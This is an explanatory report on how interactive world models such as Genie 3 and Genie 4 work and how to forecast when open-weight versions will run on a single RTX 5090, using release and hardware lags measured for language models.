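# Forecasting when interactive world models will run on consumer GPUs, from the lag between frontier and open systems

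## What interactive world models are and what it takes to run one

An interactive world model is a generative model that produces the next frames of a scene from the previous frames and the user's actions, fast enough for the user to steer it live. When the user presses the forward key on a street, the model generates the view further along it, and no artist has to build the street first. The most capable systems, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, run in data centres, while weaker ones run on a single home graphics card (GPU). *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview* (2026) describes one of these weaker systems, from a self-funded laboratory, and lists persistent spatial memory and frontier-scale fidelity among the problems still open. Forecasting how long a capability takes to get from the data centre to the home computer requires some understanding of how the model turns a key press into the next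 frame.

An ordinary video generator takes one instruction, usually a sentence or an image, and returns a finished clip. An interactive world model takes a fresh instruction every frame or every few frames. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, write this as

$$o_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(o_{t+1} \mid H_t, a_t, c_t)$$

where $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $H_t$ the history of earlier frames and actions, $a_t$ what the user is doing now, and $c_t$ any extra condition, such as a line of text asking for rain. The symbol $\phi$ stands for the model's trained parameters.

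A game engine also responds to key presses, but it does so by running a written program. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic loop, in which the engine updates the state of the game from the player's input and then renders that state to the screen. In the shooter DOOM, the state is the contents of the program's memory, and a door stays open because a value in memory marks it as open. A pure world model has no such value and instead generates a plausible continuation from recent frames and actions. The paper's model of DOOM tallied health and ammunition and opened doors, but nothing guarantees that a door will still be open when the player comes back. In some newer systems, called code-defined worlds, a game engine keeps the state and rules, and the video model only draws the picture.

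### One turn of the loop

Most models work on compressed frames rather than pixels. An encoder compresses each frame into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder later turns latents back into pixels. Valevski and colleagues built on the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, whose encoder reduces every patch of 8 by 8 pixels to four numbers, so a frame of 320 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 40 by 32. A session also needs an initial input. The system in *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) starts from a short clip of real gameplay, and others start from a single image.

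When the player presses a key, the model converts the press into numbers the network can use. Valevski and colleagues trained one set of numbers for each action and fed it in place of the text prompt. Mouse movement is continuous, so the Matrix-Game series of open models joins mouse values directly to the visual data and brings in keys through a separate attention layer, according to Liu and colleagues.

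The picture itself comes out of noise. During training, a diffusion model receives clean data $x_0$ mixed with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

and learns to undo the mixing at every noise level $t$. To generate, the machine starts from pure noise and runs the network several times, and each pass, or denoising step, leaves a cleaner picture. Self Forcing, a training method on which many streaming models build, uses four steps, with noise levels that *Deep Forcing* (2025) gives as 1,000, 750, 500, 250 and finally 0. At each step the network takes in the earlier frames and the player's action along with the noise, which is why the result continues the scene and obeys the key. In practice most streaming models denoise a short group of frames together, called a chunk.

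The last piece of the loop is the KV cache. An attention layer compares each element of the new chunk (a token) with a "key" for every earlier token and draws on the matching "value". The model stores these keys and values in the cache to avoid recomputing them for every chunk. In *In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time* (2026), the network reads the stored entries of all preceding chunks while it denoises a new one, then runs again on the clean chunk at noise level zero to write that chunk's own entry. A four-step model therefore makes five passes per chunk. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) draws the process as a chain of alternating chunks and caches, in which each chunk depends on the cache before it. The decoder turns the clean latents into pixels, the player reacts, and the loop begins again.

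### Why chunks allow steering, and what they cost

A standard video diffusion model denoises all the frames of a clip together, and attention runs in both directions, so the first frame depends on the last as much as the last on the first. By the time a viewer can see frame 1, frame 80 already exists, and a key press at frame 40 has nothing left to influence. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Forcing*, state the point flatly: generating every frame in one shot prevents interaction. The alternative is to break the probability of a video into a product,

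$$p(x^{1:N}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

in which each frame or chunk depends only on what came before it. The future stays open, and the player's next action can enter as a condition.

Speed was a second obstacle. *Oasis* (2024), in which the start-ups Decart and Etched announced a playable model, estimated that comparable text-to-video systems took 10 to 20 seconds to make one second of video, even on several GPUs.

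During training, a model continues real footage, but during play it continues frames it has just generated, and small flaws in those frames carry over into the next ones and grow. Valevski and colleagues show a run in which the player stands still and the picture decays quickly after 20 to 30 frames. To counter this, they added varying amounts of noise to the past frames during training and gave the network the noise level, so that it learned to correct flaws in them. This worked well, at least for DOOM. When raters compared three-second clips of the simulation, taken after 5 to 10 minutes of play, with clips of the real game, they picked the real one half the time, no better than chance. The researchers, who knew what to look for, could often tell the two apart within seconds.

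Forgetting has been harder to fix. The DOOM model could use only the past 64 frames, a little over three seconds. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, found that walking up to a wall in their model of the shooter Counter-Strike could make it generate a new weapon or a different part of the map. They expected more data and a larger model to fix many of its faults, but not this one. Oasis had the same problem. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Genie 2* that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground was enough to replace the whole world. A longer history helps, but it takes up memory and can also weaken control. Liu and colleagues describe how a model that relies heavily on past frames responds less to what the player does now.

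### What decides whether a machine can run one

Throughput is the number of frames a machine generates per second (FPS). Latency is the time from a key press to the first frame that reflects it. Both follow from how long one chunk takes. If a chunk holds $c$ frames, needs $n$ passes of $s$ seconds each, and takes $d$ seconds to decode, then

$$\text{chunk time} = ns + d, \qquad \text{FPS} = \frac{c}{ns + d}$$

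provided the machine does these things one after another. The DOOM model makes one frame at a time, with four passes of 10 milliseconds and 10 more for decoding: 50 milliseconds, or 20 FPS, on one of Google's TPU chips. It feeds past frames in directly and so needs no extra pass for a cache.

A system can have high throughput and still respond slowly. Suppose one machine produces 4 frames every 0.2 seconds and another produces 12 frames every 0.6 seconds. Both run at 20 FPS. But if the model reads the keyboard only when it starts a chunk, a key press must wait for the rest of the current chunk and then for all of the next one. The delay is 0.2 to 0.4 seconds on the first machine and 0.6 to 1.2 seconds on the second, before any delay from a network or a screen. Buffering adds to the delay, because frames waiting in a queue were generated before the newest key press. The multiplayer system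 mentioned above keeps its queue short partly for this sort of reason, and it stops generating when the queue is full so that the model cannot run ahead of the display.

Four quantities settle whether a given machine can keep up: parameters, tokens per frame, denoising steps and memory.

The model's parameters have to fit in the graphics card's memory, and every pass uses them. A model with 5 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 10 GB before it generates anything.

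The number of tokens per frame depends on the resolution and how much the encoder compresses the image. Doubling both height and width quadruples the number of tokens. Attention within a frame then takes sixteen times as much computation, because it compares every token with every other. Stronger compression reduces the number of tokens but loses detail. The encoder in the DOOM model damaged the small figures in the status bar, so Valevski and colleagues retrained the decoder to reduce the damage.

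According to *Video Generation Models as World Models* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the computation needed for sampling is proportional to the number of denoising steps. The baseline model in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) ran at 0.8 FPS on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, with 64 steps per frame. Using four steps raised that to 9.1 FPS, still under half the target of 20, and the quality was poor. The DOOM model's quality, however, was no worse with four steps than with 20 or more. Valevski and colleagues suspect that a narrow range of images and strong guidance from the previous frames explain this. Alonso and colleagues show the effect of uncertainty in the Atari game Boxing, where the opponent's next move is hard to predict. A single step blends the possible moves into a blur, while several steps produce one of them. How few steps a model can use therefore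 depends on how predictable its world is, so a result from one old game does not carry over to open worlds.

Memory has to hold the KV cache as well as the parameters, and the cache grows with every chunk. *ReWorld* (2026) reports that at 720p an unlimited cache fills the device well before a session is long enough to test whether the model remembers places. *WorldPager* (2026) reports that an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB, runs out of memory at chunk 21, after 16 seconds of video. Moving the cache to the computer's main memory extends that to 2.8 minutes. Each chunk takes about 1.2 seconds to compute and holds roughly three quarters of a second of video, so the card was also too slow for live play at that setting. Systems usually cap the cache. Self Forcing keeps only the most recent frames. ReWorld also retrieves six stored views from positions near the player's current one, which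 uses fewer resources than keeping everything to remember a place.

### The first systems, in 2024

Neural networks had imitated simple games for some years, but the present line of interactive world models began with four systems in 2024. In February, *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) presented a Google DeepMind model with 11 billion parameters that turned an image or a sketch into a playable two-dimensional world. It had learned eight actions from game videos, without any record of the keys the players had pressed. It ran at about one frame per second with 16 frames of memory, and the developers did not release the weights (the trained parameters). DIAMOND, by Alonso and colleagues, followed in May as a way of training game-playing agents. A later version with 381 million parameters imitated one Counter-Strike map and ran at 10 frames per second on an RTX 3090 gaming card. GameNGen,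 the DOOM model, came in August. At the end of October, Decart and Etched put a Minecraft-like world online that ran at 20 frames per second, and released a smaller version, *Oasis 500M*, that people could download and run themselves. Within a year, the field had a large general model that outsiders could not use and small, narrow models that ran at home. Since a consumer GPU could already run some world model in 2024, a forecast has to specify which capability it is about.

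### Release lag, hardware lag and total lag

The frontier system at any date is the most capable one that a developer has shown in public, whether or not outsiders can use it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, whatever the licence says about use. The release lag is the time from when a frontier system first shows a capability to when an open-weight model matches it on any hardware. The hardware lag is the time from then until an open-weight model matches it on a single consumer GPU. The reference card is NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory. The total lag is the sum of the release and hardware lags.

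Suppose that in January a company shows a world that a player can explore for ten minutes, with every street unchanged when she returns to it. In September an open-weight model does the same on eight data-centre GPUs, and the following February a compressed version does it on one RTX 5090. The release lag is eight months and the hardware lag is five, for a total of thirteen. If the September model had already fitted on the RTX 5090, the hardware lag would have been zero. If the February version keeps the streets consistent for only three minutes, it doesn't match the January world, and the hardware lag continues until a version does. The two lags should be estimated separately because the release lag depends on what other developers train and choose to publish, while the hardware lag depends on engineering and the cards on sale.

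A game studio starting a project that will take years has to guess whether players will run the model on their own cards or whether the studio will pay for servers during every hour of play. Decart and Etched called the price of serving such models a hidden bottleneck, though Etched was building a chip meant to lower that price. In robotics, several groups use world models to supplement real interaction data, which Liu and colleagues describe as expensive and laborious to collect. Whether a small laboratory can do the same depends on what its own machines can run. The Atari version of DIAMOND is a modest precedent, since each training run took about 2.9 days on one RTX 4090.

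People who plan for misuse, or write rules against it, also need an estimate of the total lag. Bruce and colleagues said they withheld Genie's weights partly because they wanted any later release to be safe and responsible. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts, and a regulator can order it to do so. The developer can do none of this with a copy on someone's home computer. For rules that work through the provider's servers, the total lag is roughly the time from the first demonstration of a capability to the day people can use it without the provider.

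## Stating the forecast question so that it can be settled

The question of when a world model will run on a consumer GPU was settled in 2024 if DIAMOND's Counter-Strike map, which ran on a gaming card that year, counts. It was still open in early December 2026 if the model must generate whatever world the user describes, in sharp pictures with sound, and keep it consistent for minutes. Two forecasters can therefore give dates years apart and both be right unless they first agree on what must run, how well, on which card, and who checks.

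### What the wording has to fix

Liu and colleagues expect an interactive world model to offer frame-level control, keep its world consistent over a long session, and respond immediately. These criteria describe the field well, but they don't include the numbers needed to settle a forecast question.

The range of worlds a model must generate probably affects the forecast date most. DIAMOND could be small because it had one map to learn. General models mostly start from large video generators trained on internet footage, which need far more compute to run. If the question does not require worlds made from any image or description, another single-game model will settle it. The question should also specify whether things in the world must move by themselves. In WonderWorld, one of the earlier systems in the survey by Liu and colleagues, the user can travel through a scene, but nothing in it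 moves.

Requirements for resolution and frame rate can leave loopholes. A 720p frame has 921,600 pixels, four times as many as a frame of 640 by 360. A developer can generate the smaller frame and enlarge it with a separate upscaling program, or generate 12 frames per second and insert an interpolated frame between each pair. The question has to specify whether upscaled and interpolated frames count. It also needs a separate limit on latency, which frame rate does not measure.

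Sustaining coherent play for a long time and preserving places the player has left are separate abilities, though people often confuse them. A model may generate a convincing town for ten minutes but change the street behind the player every time she turns round, while another keeps every street the same but stops after one minute.

It is easier to check whether a model accepts text prompts during play and whether it produces audio, although both abilities come in degrees. Making it rain is less demanding than adding a character who joins the action, and the sound of wind is less demanding than speech that answers the user. Finally, the question has to specify the graphics card.

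### The marks set by Genie 3 and Genie 4

Google DeepMind's two latest world models are the natural reference points. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced *Genie 3*, which turns a text prompt into a world the user can navigate at 720p and 24 frames per second. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes the successor, which the company showed on 27 October 2026. It generates both picture and sound, including characters' speech, and lets the user change the world by typing.

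| | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First shown | 5 August 2025 | 27 October 2026 |
| Open to subscribers | 29 January 2026, in the US | 18 November 2026 |
| Picture | 720p, 24 FPS | not given on the model page |
| Coherent play | "a few minutes" | up to two minutes, in press reports |
| Memory of places left | up to one minute | not given on the model page |
| Longest public session | 60 seconds, then 3 minutes from 18 November 2026 | about one minute |
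| Text edits during play | shown August 2025, public November 2026 | yes |
| Audio | none | ambient sound, music, speech |
| Size, hardware, running cost | undisclosed | undisclosed |

Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that Genie 3's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory reaches back as far as one minute. These durations refer to different things. If a player leaves a Greek temple and returns 50 seconds later, the trees beside it should be where they were. If she returns after three minutes, the temple may still look convincing, but the trees may differ because the model can no longer draw on the earlier view.

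A third figure comes from the service through which Google sells access. When Google opened Genie 3 to AI Ultra subscribers, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) gave a limit of 60 seconds per world. This was a limit of the prototype, since Parker-Holder and Fruchter had already described several minutes of interaction. Google's *Genie 4 is now available* announced an increase to three minutes.

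The figures for Genie 4 are harder to reconcile. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, and The Indian Express both reported that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit. Genie 3's limit would then have been one minute, which fits either its visual memory or the 60-second cap then in force, but not its "few minutes" of coherent play. Neither article specifies which limit was doubled. Google DeepMind's page listed a few minutes of continuous interaction while only invited testers had access. After the public release, Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) reported that the page currently gave about one minute. Google recommends Genie 3 to users who want longer runs.

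So the newest system is not the strongest on every dimension, and "as good as the frontier" is a poor criterion without a named system and a number. The starting date of a lag also depends on the dimension. Live text edits predate Genie 4. Parker-Holder and Fruchter showed them in August 2025 under the name "promptable world events", but Google left them out of the first public version, and subscribers got them for Genie 3 only in November 2026, fifteen months later. Genie 4 was Google's first real-time world model with native sound, but according to The Indian Express, the start-up Runway had released GWM Worlds 2, which also generates audio, some months before. A forecaster who dates real-time audio from 27 October 2026 will therefore measure a lag that is too short.

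Google DeepMind has not disclosed how many parameters either model has, what hardware it runs on or what an hour of play costs to generate. No paper accompanied Genie 3, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google’s Genie 3 Is What Science Fiction Looks Like* (2025) pointed out. The news report *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 “world model” that creates real-time interactive simulations* infers from the lack of public access that the model must need a great deal of processing power. That may well be right, but Parker-Holder and Fruchter said the preview was small because of safety and the wish for early feedback, so restricted access is weak evidence of how much it needs. The subscription price is also weak evidence, since a company can sell access at a loss. Outsiders cannot work out whether Genie 3 would fit into the memory of an RTX 5090, so a question about matching Genie can only compare what appears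 on the screen.

### How to compare quality

A model can generate 720p at 24 frames per second and still produce mush, so the question also needs some test of quality. The oldest kind compares generated frames with real ones. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, for pixel values from 0 to 255, is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. Valevski and colleagues reported 29.4 for their DOOM model when it predicted the next frame from real ones, about the level of a compressed JPEG image. When the model ran on its own frames, small differences in movement speed carried the generated player away from the recorded one, and the score fell even where the picture still looked right. An invented world raises a more basic problem, because no real recording of it exists to compare with.

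Other benchmarks don't need a matching recording. VBench, a widely used benchmark for video generators, scores finished clips on sixteen qualities, including flicker, smoothness of motion and steadiness of the background. A clip in which hardly anything happens does well on all three, so VBench also scores the amount of movement. WorldScore, which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests control as well as appearance by asking a model to follow specified camera paths through a series of scenes. Both benchmarks score finished videos, so they don't measure the delay after a key press, and a model that takes an hour per clip can score as well as one that runs live. Liu and colleagues sort the benchmarks in their survey into open-world exploration, game engines, driving and robotics. A high score in one field transfers poorly to another, since a driving model may predict traffic very well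 without ever having to keep the contents of a living room consistent.

Memory needs its own test, in which the player leaves a place and comes back. A fair test checks the things that ought to stay put, such as walls, doors and hills. Scoring how closely the two views agree overall would penalize a good simulation, because a crowd or a river should keep moving while the player looks elsewhere. Liu and colleagues criticize many models for letting only the visible part of the world evolve.

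A blind preference test is the most direct way to compare overall appearance. Raters watch two recordings that start from the same image, one from each system, and choose the better one. If the systems are equally good, each should win about half the time. A question could count the open model as a match if raters choose it in at least 45% of 400 comparisons. A truly equal model would then fail about 2% of the time by chance, and a model that raters choose only 40% of the time would pass about 2% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the equal model would fail about 14% of the time. These figures assume independent judgments, so the test should use many different worlds rather than hundreds of votes on the same five. Raters also can't judge the controls from a recording. A model that doesn't respond to the player's inputs could still win if its scenery is attractive, so the preference test should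 be used in addition to the tests of latency and control.

Closed systems make all of this harder. An outsider can play Genie in a browser and replay the same key presses, but cannot set the random noise or separate the model's own delay from the network's. Google lists camera latency as an unsolved problem but publishes no figure for it. It also screens user inputs and model outputs, so a comparison can cover only worlds that pass the screening. Google DeepMind notes that it shortened the recordings on its page. Session limits can also make a claim impossible to check. Until November 2026, no subscriber could test whether Genie 3 remembered a place after a full minute, because the session had ended by then. Google's Genie researchers say in heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* that developers build very different things under the name "world model" and that direct comparison is hardly possible.

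Rivas and colleagues mention that users can download videos of their Genie explorations, which offers a partial remedy if Google changes or withdraws the model before a forecast question is settled. Whoever opens the question can record Genie now on a set of starting images, keep the images private so that no developer trains on them, and use the recordings later.

### Whether a code-defined world counts

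The forecast date may depend considerably on whether code-defined worlds count, because in those worlds the game engine handles memory, which is very hard for video models.

The argument for counting a hybrid system is that users care about the result, not how it is produced. A player who returns to a door they left open doesn't care whether the network or separate code kept it open, and neither does a studio choosing what to ship. Google DeepMind is also moving towards hybrids. The Indian Express quotes its view that "a promising path for future progress lies in hybrid world models", which combine code and language models with generated pixels. Genie 4 already relies on more than its video model. According to Mynavi News, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a goal into steps and checks the generated frames to determine whether each step has succeeded. A rule that counted only a single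 unaided network would therefore hold home computers to a stricter standard than data centres.

The case against counting systems that use a game engine is that home computers have run game engines for decades. If any engine were allowed, someone could meet the forecast's criterion by putting a generative filter over an existing game, although people built that world by hand. An engine also handles only the events its rules cover. If a user types that the bridge should turn into a flock of birds, the system needs either a rule for that or a model that can generate the change without one. Parker-Holder and Fruchter similarly contrast Genie 3 with methods that rely on an explicit 3D representation. They argue that such methods produce consistent spaces to walk through, but less dynamic ones.

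A language model that writes new rules on request would weaken the objection about range, but it would have to share the GPU with the video model for the world to still run locally. Whether to count code-defined worlds depends on the purpose of the forecast. If the aim is to predict what people will be able to play at home, they should count, provided that the software builds them from the user's prompt. They should be left out of a forecast of how long Genie 3's ability takes to spread, because Genie 3's memory is inside the network. The two strictest questions below exclude them, but the resolver should also note a second date for code-defined systems, which takes almost no extra work.

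### Which card

The RTX 5090 was the most powerful gaming card NVIDIA sold when it launched in January 2025, at a list price of $1,999. Most players own a much cheaper card. In Valve's monthly survey of computers used on Steam, its online game store, the RTX 3060 and RTX 4060 families were at or near the top of the list through 2025. These are mid-range cards, mostly with 8 or 12 GB of memory.

A studio that wants to sell a game has good reason to target the graphics cards that many players own. A capability that needs an RTX 5090 reaches only a small part of the studio's market, so "consumer GPU" is almost the wrong name for that card in this context. The Steam survey is the best public guide to what players own, though it covers only Steam users who agree to take part and lists laptop chips separately from desktop cards of the same name.

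The top card is better for measuring a lag. It stays the same, whereas the most common card changes as people upgrade, so a model could start to run on that card without anyone improving the model. The top card also suits people who worry about misuse, since a few determined users with expensive cards are enough to put a capability beyond a provider's control. The questions below therefore name the RTX 5090. A studio can substitute the desktop card with the largest share in the Steam survey for the month in which it opens the question, without changing the rest of the wording. Better still, a tester can report the slowest card on which a model passes, and the studio can add up the survey shares of all cards at least that fast.

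### Three questions

The same rules apply to all three questions. Both the weights and the code must be downloadable, so a game that ships with a locked model does not count. The model must run on one desktop computer with one RTX 5090, no more than 64 GB of main memory and no network connection, and any language model that helps it must run there too. Developers may use quantization (storing the model's numbers with fewer bits), upscaling and inserted frames. These methods are allowed because nobody outside Google knows whether Genie uses them, and because the latency limit and the raters guard against their abuse.

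When the question opens, its owner picks forty starting images with short descriptions: ten natural landscapes, ten animated or fantastic scenes, ten historical or present-day places, and ten scenes with moving water, changing light or collisions. The owner records Genie 3 and Genie 4 on each image, replaces any that Google's screening rejects, and keeps the set private until a candidate model appears. A tester with no tie to the model's developer then runs the tests and publishes the recordings. The date that counts is the day the last necessary file became available, even if the test comes months later. The forecaster adds a deadline so that the question can be given a probability.

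**Loose.** *When will an open-weight model first let a user explore a world made from an image of the user's choice, live, on one RTX 5090?*

The model must generate at least 640 by 360 pixels at an average of 15 frames per second, with a median delay of no more than one second from key press to visible response. In at least 30 of the 40 worlds, the user must be able to walk and turn for one minute before the picture freezes, dissolves or stops responding to the controls. The model does not need memory of places, support for text prompts, or audio. Worlds defined in code count if the software builds them from the image. Forecasters should test the models already released before naming a future date.

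**Middle.** *When will an open-weight model first match Genie 3, as Google DeepMind announced it in August 2025, on one RTX 5090?*

- The picture is at least 1280 by 720 pixels at an average of 24 frames per second, with a median delay of no more than half a second. The limit is lenient because Genie's own delay is unknown.
- At least 30 of the 40 worlds stay coherent and controllable for two minutes, the least that "a few minutes" can mean.
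- In at least 30 worlds, the player leaves a place, returns 60 seconds later and finds three fixed landmarks, noted beforehand, where they were.
- In at least 30 worlds, a typed instruction during play changes the weather or adds an object within ten seconds, and the rest of the scene survives.
- In a blind test with ten raters for each of the 40 worlds, the raters choose the model over the stored Genie 3 recordings in at least 45% of the 400 comparisons.
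- No game engine or other program keeps the state of the world, though a language model may plan events and check frames. The resolver notes separately when a code-defined system first meets the other conditions.

**Strict.** *When will an open-weight model first match Genie 4, as Google released it to subscribers in November 2026, on one RTX 5090?*

The model must meet every condition of the middle question and also generate its own sound while running at full speed. In at least 30 of the 40 worlds, the sound must fit what is on the screen and change when the scene changes. In at least seven of ten further worlds, a character close to the player must give a relevant spoken answer to a typed remark. The blind test uses the stored recordings of Genie 4 instead of Genie 3, with the sound on. Both sides are cut to the same length, at most one minute, because Genie 4 ran for about that long for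 its first subscribers. The threshold remains 45% of 400 comparisons.

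## How to measure a lag, with language models as the example

A date for any of these three questions has to be based on how long earlier capabilities took to reach open models and home computers. World models provide little evidence of this because there are few of them and they have no common test. The evidence from language models is much better, since developers have released hundreds of them since 2023, outsiders have tested them on the same benchmarks, and several groups have already measured the lag. This makes the methods and their pitfalls easier to see.

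### A lag is a difference between dates

Choose a capability level $c$, such as a score of 60% on some exam. Let $T_{\text{frontier}}(c)$ be the first date on which any frontier model reached at least $c$, and $T_{\text{open}}(c)$ the first date on which any open-weight model did. The release lag at that level is

$$L(c) = T_{\text{open}}(c) - T_{\text{frontier}}(c)$$

Putting the first model that runs on one consumer GPU in place of the first open model gives the total lag.

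Individual exams are poor scales for this, because weak models all score near the bottom and strong ones near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, joined about 40 of them into one scale. They gave each model $m$ a single capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, then fitted

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

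where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. They concede that one number per model is an oversimplification. The public version, kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The measured lag depends heavily on the level $c$. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, as TIME reported. In the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, GPT-4 has 126.2 and Llama 129.0. The frontier barely rose after GPT-4 until Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first closed model above 129.0, came out 33 days before Llama. Llama's lag was therefore about 16 months at GPT-4's level but about one month at its own.

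A gap in score is a different quantity. It compares the best frontier model and the best open model on a single date $t$:

$$G(t) = S_{\text{frontier}}(t) - S_{\text{open}}(t)$$

If the frontier rises at a steady $v$ points a year, a gap of $G$ points is a lag of roughly $G/v$ years. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 6 points a year among ordinary language models and by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A gap of 8 points is a lag of 16 months at the slower rate and 7 months at the faster one. So when the frontier accelerates, the lag can shrink even while the gap in score widens.

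Two releases by the Chinese developer Moonshot show how the gap in ECI scores can widen while the lag in months shrinks. When its open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, the best closed model was 4.2 points ahead, and closed models had reached K2 Thinking's score 6.7 months earlier. When Kimi K3 followed in July 2026, the gap was 5.2 points but the lag was only 4.7 months, counting to 27 July, Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. The closed frontier had gained about 3 points between April and October 2025, then 12 more by the following June. Each score has an error of two or three points, so the gap may not really have widened, but faster progress at the frontier can still widen the gap while shortening the lag. When the frontier stalls, open models get closer in score, but the lag keeps growing because the level they are trying to reach gets older.

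The lag is the right measure for a question about a fixed capability, such as Genie 3 as Google announced it. Someone who wants to know whether home users will have anything comparable to the best system of 2028 also needs to know the gap.

### Three pairs from Epoch AI's table

The most useful data for home computers come from *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, which Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI published in August 2025. They collected scores, with dates, for frontier models and for open models small enough to fit on one gaming GPU. One of their four measures is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing scores about 25%.

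| Model for one gaming card | Score | Released | First frontier model at that level | Score | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 36% | 24 June 2024 | GPT-4 Preview (OpenAI) | 42% | 6 November 2023 | 7.6 months |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 57.5% | 12 December 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 60% | 12 September 2024 | 3.0 months |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | 74% | 15 July 2025 | o1 (OpenAI) | 75% | 5 December 2024 | 7.3 months |

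The scores and dates are Epoch AI's. The lags are simple subtractions made here and do not appear in its analysis.

Most of the spread arises because the frontier moves in steps. OpenAI's o1 raised the record from 62% to 75% in one release, so every level from 63% to 75% has the same starting date, and a lag measured low on a step like this will nearly always look short. A small academic model, s1.1-32B, scored 63.6% ten weeks after o1, while EXAONE came close to 75% after seven months. Phi-4's lag is short for the same reason, since its score of 57.5% lies in the middle of an earlier step, from 54% to 62%.

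Small differences in score can also move the starting date by months. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 35% in July 2023, one point (about two questions) below Gemma's later result. Setting the level at 35% instead of 36% increases Gemma's lag from 7.6 months to 11.5.

Epoch AI also raised its size limit during the period, from 28 billion parameters to 40 billion, when the RTX 5090 replaced the RTX 4090 as the top gaming card. Gemma and Phi-4 are under the lower limit, but EXAONE, with 32 billion parameters, is over it. No model in the table with under 28 billion parameters reached 74%, so for owners of the older card that lag had not ended by August 2025.

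To smooth out the steps, Somala and Emberson fitted one straight line through the record-setting frontier models and another through the best small open ones, then averaged the distance between the lines. The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on the broader exam MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and 12.4 on LM Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. The published range of 6 to 12 months comes from these results.

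Extending fitted lines is risky. On LM Arena, the small models gained 125 points a year and the frontier models 80. The best small model in the table was 79 points behind the best frontier model, so at those rates the gap would close in less than two years, and soon after that a model on a gaming card would outscore every model in the data centres. Part of the small models' faster rise must come from the larger card, a gain home users get once per generation of cards.

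One reason to expect longer hardware lags for interactive world models is that they have to keep up with the player as well as fit on the card. The size limits above concern only memory, so a language model that fits but answers slowly still counts as a match.

### What the published figures compare

Published estimates of how far open language models lag behind the frontier range from 3 to 22 months. Most come from Epoch AI, whose latest results are in *Open-weight models*, a page last updated in autumn 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

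| Estimate | Open models compared with the frontier | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, before August 2025 | any size | not restated in 2025 | 5 to 22 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | those that fit on one gaming card | two exams, a composite index, user votes | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | any size, January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | any size, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
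| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | any size | questions on photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | any size, led by GLM-5.3 | cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates are not directly comparable because they use different tests and different rules for what counts as a match. They put the past lag at up to 22 months for open models of any size, but at most 12 months for those that run on gaming cards. On one measure over the same period, the first lag could not be longer than the second, because open models of any size include those that run on gaming cards. For the same reason, subtracting the 4-month lag for open models from the 6 to 12 months for gaming cards does not give the lag due to hardware.

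The rule for deciding when an open model has caught up can by itself raise the measured lag by half. For the May 2026 figure, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI took the best open model on each day of the year and looked for the most recent frontier record that was not significantly better. They re-estimated all the scores many times from resampled data, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is generous, because an open model can pass it even when the frontier model is probably better. When they required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The average gap in score was 8 points, which at 14 points a year is 6.9 months, closer to the stricter figure.

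AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. AISI also ran the models through a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older, while V4-Pro fell short of even a second-rank closed model seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Still, a longer lag on long tasks would fit with open models being better at answering questions than at sustained work, which is relevant to forecasting ten-minute worlds.

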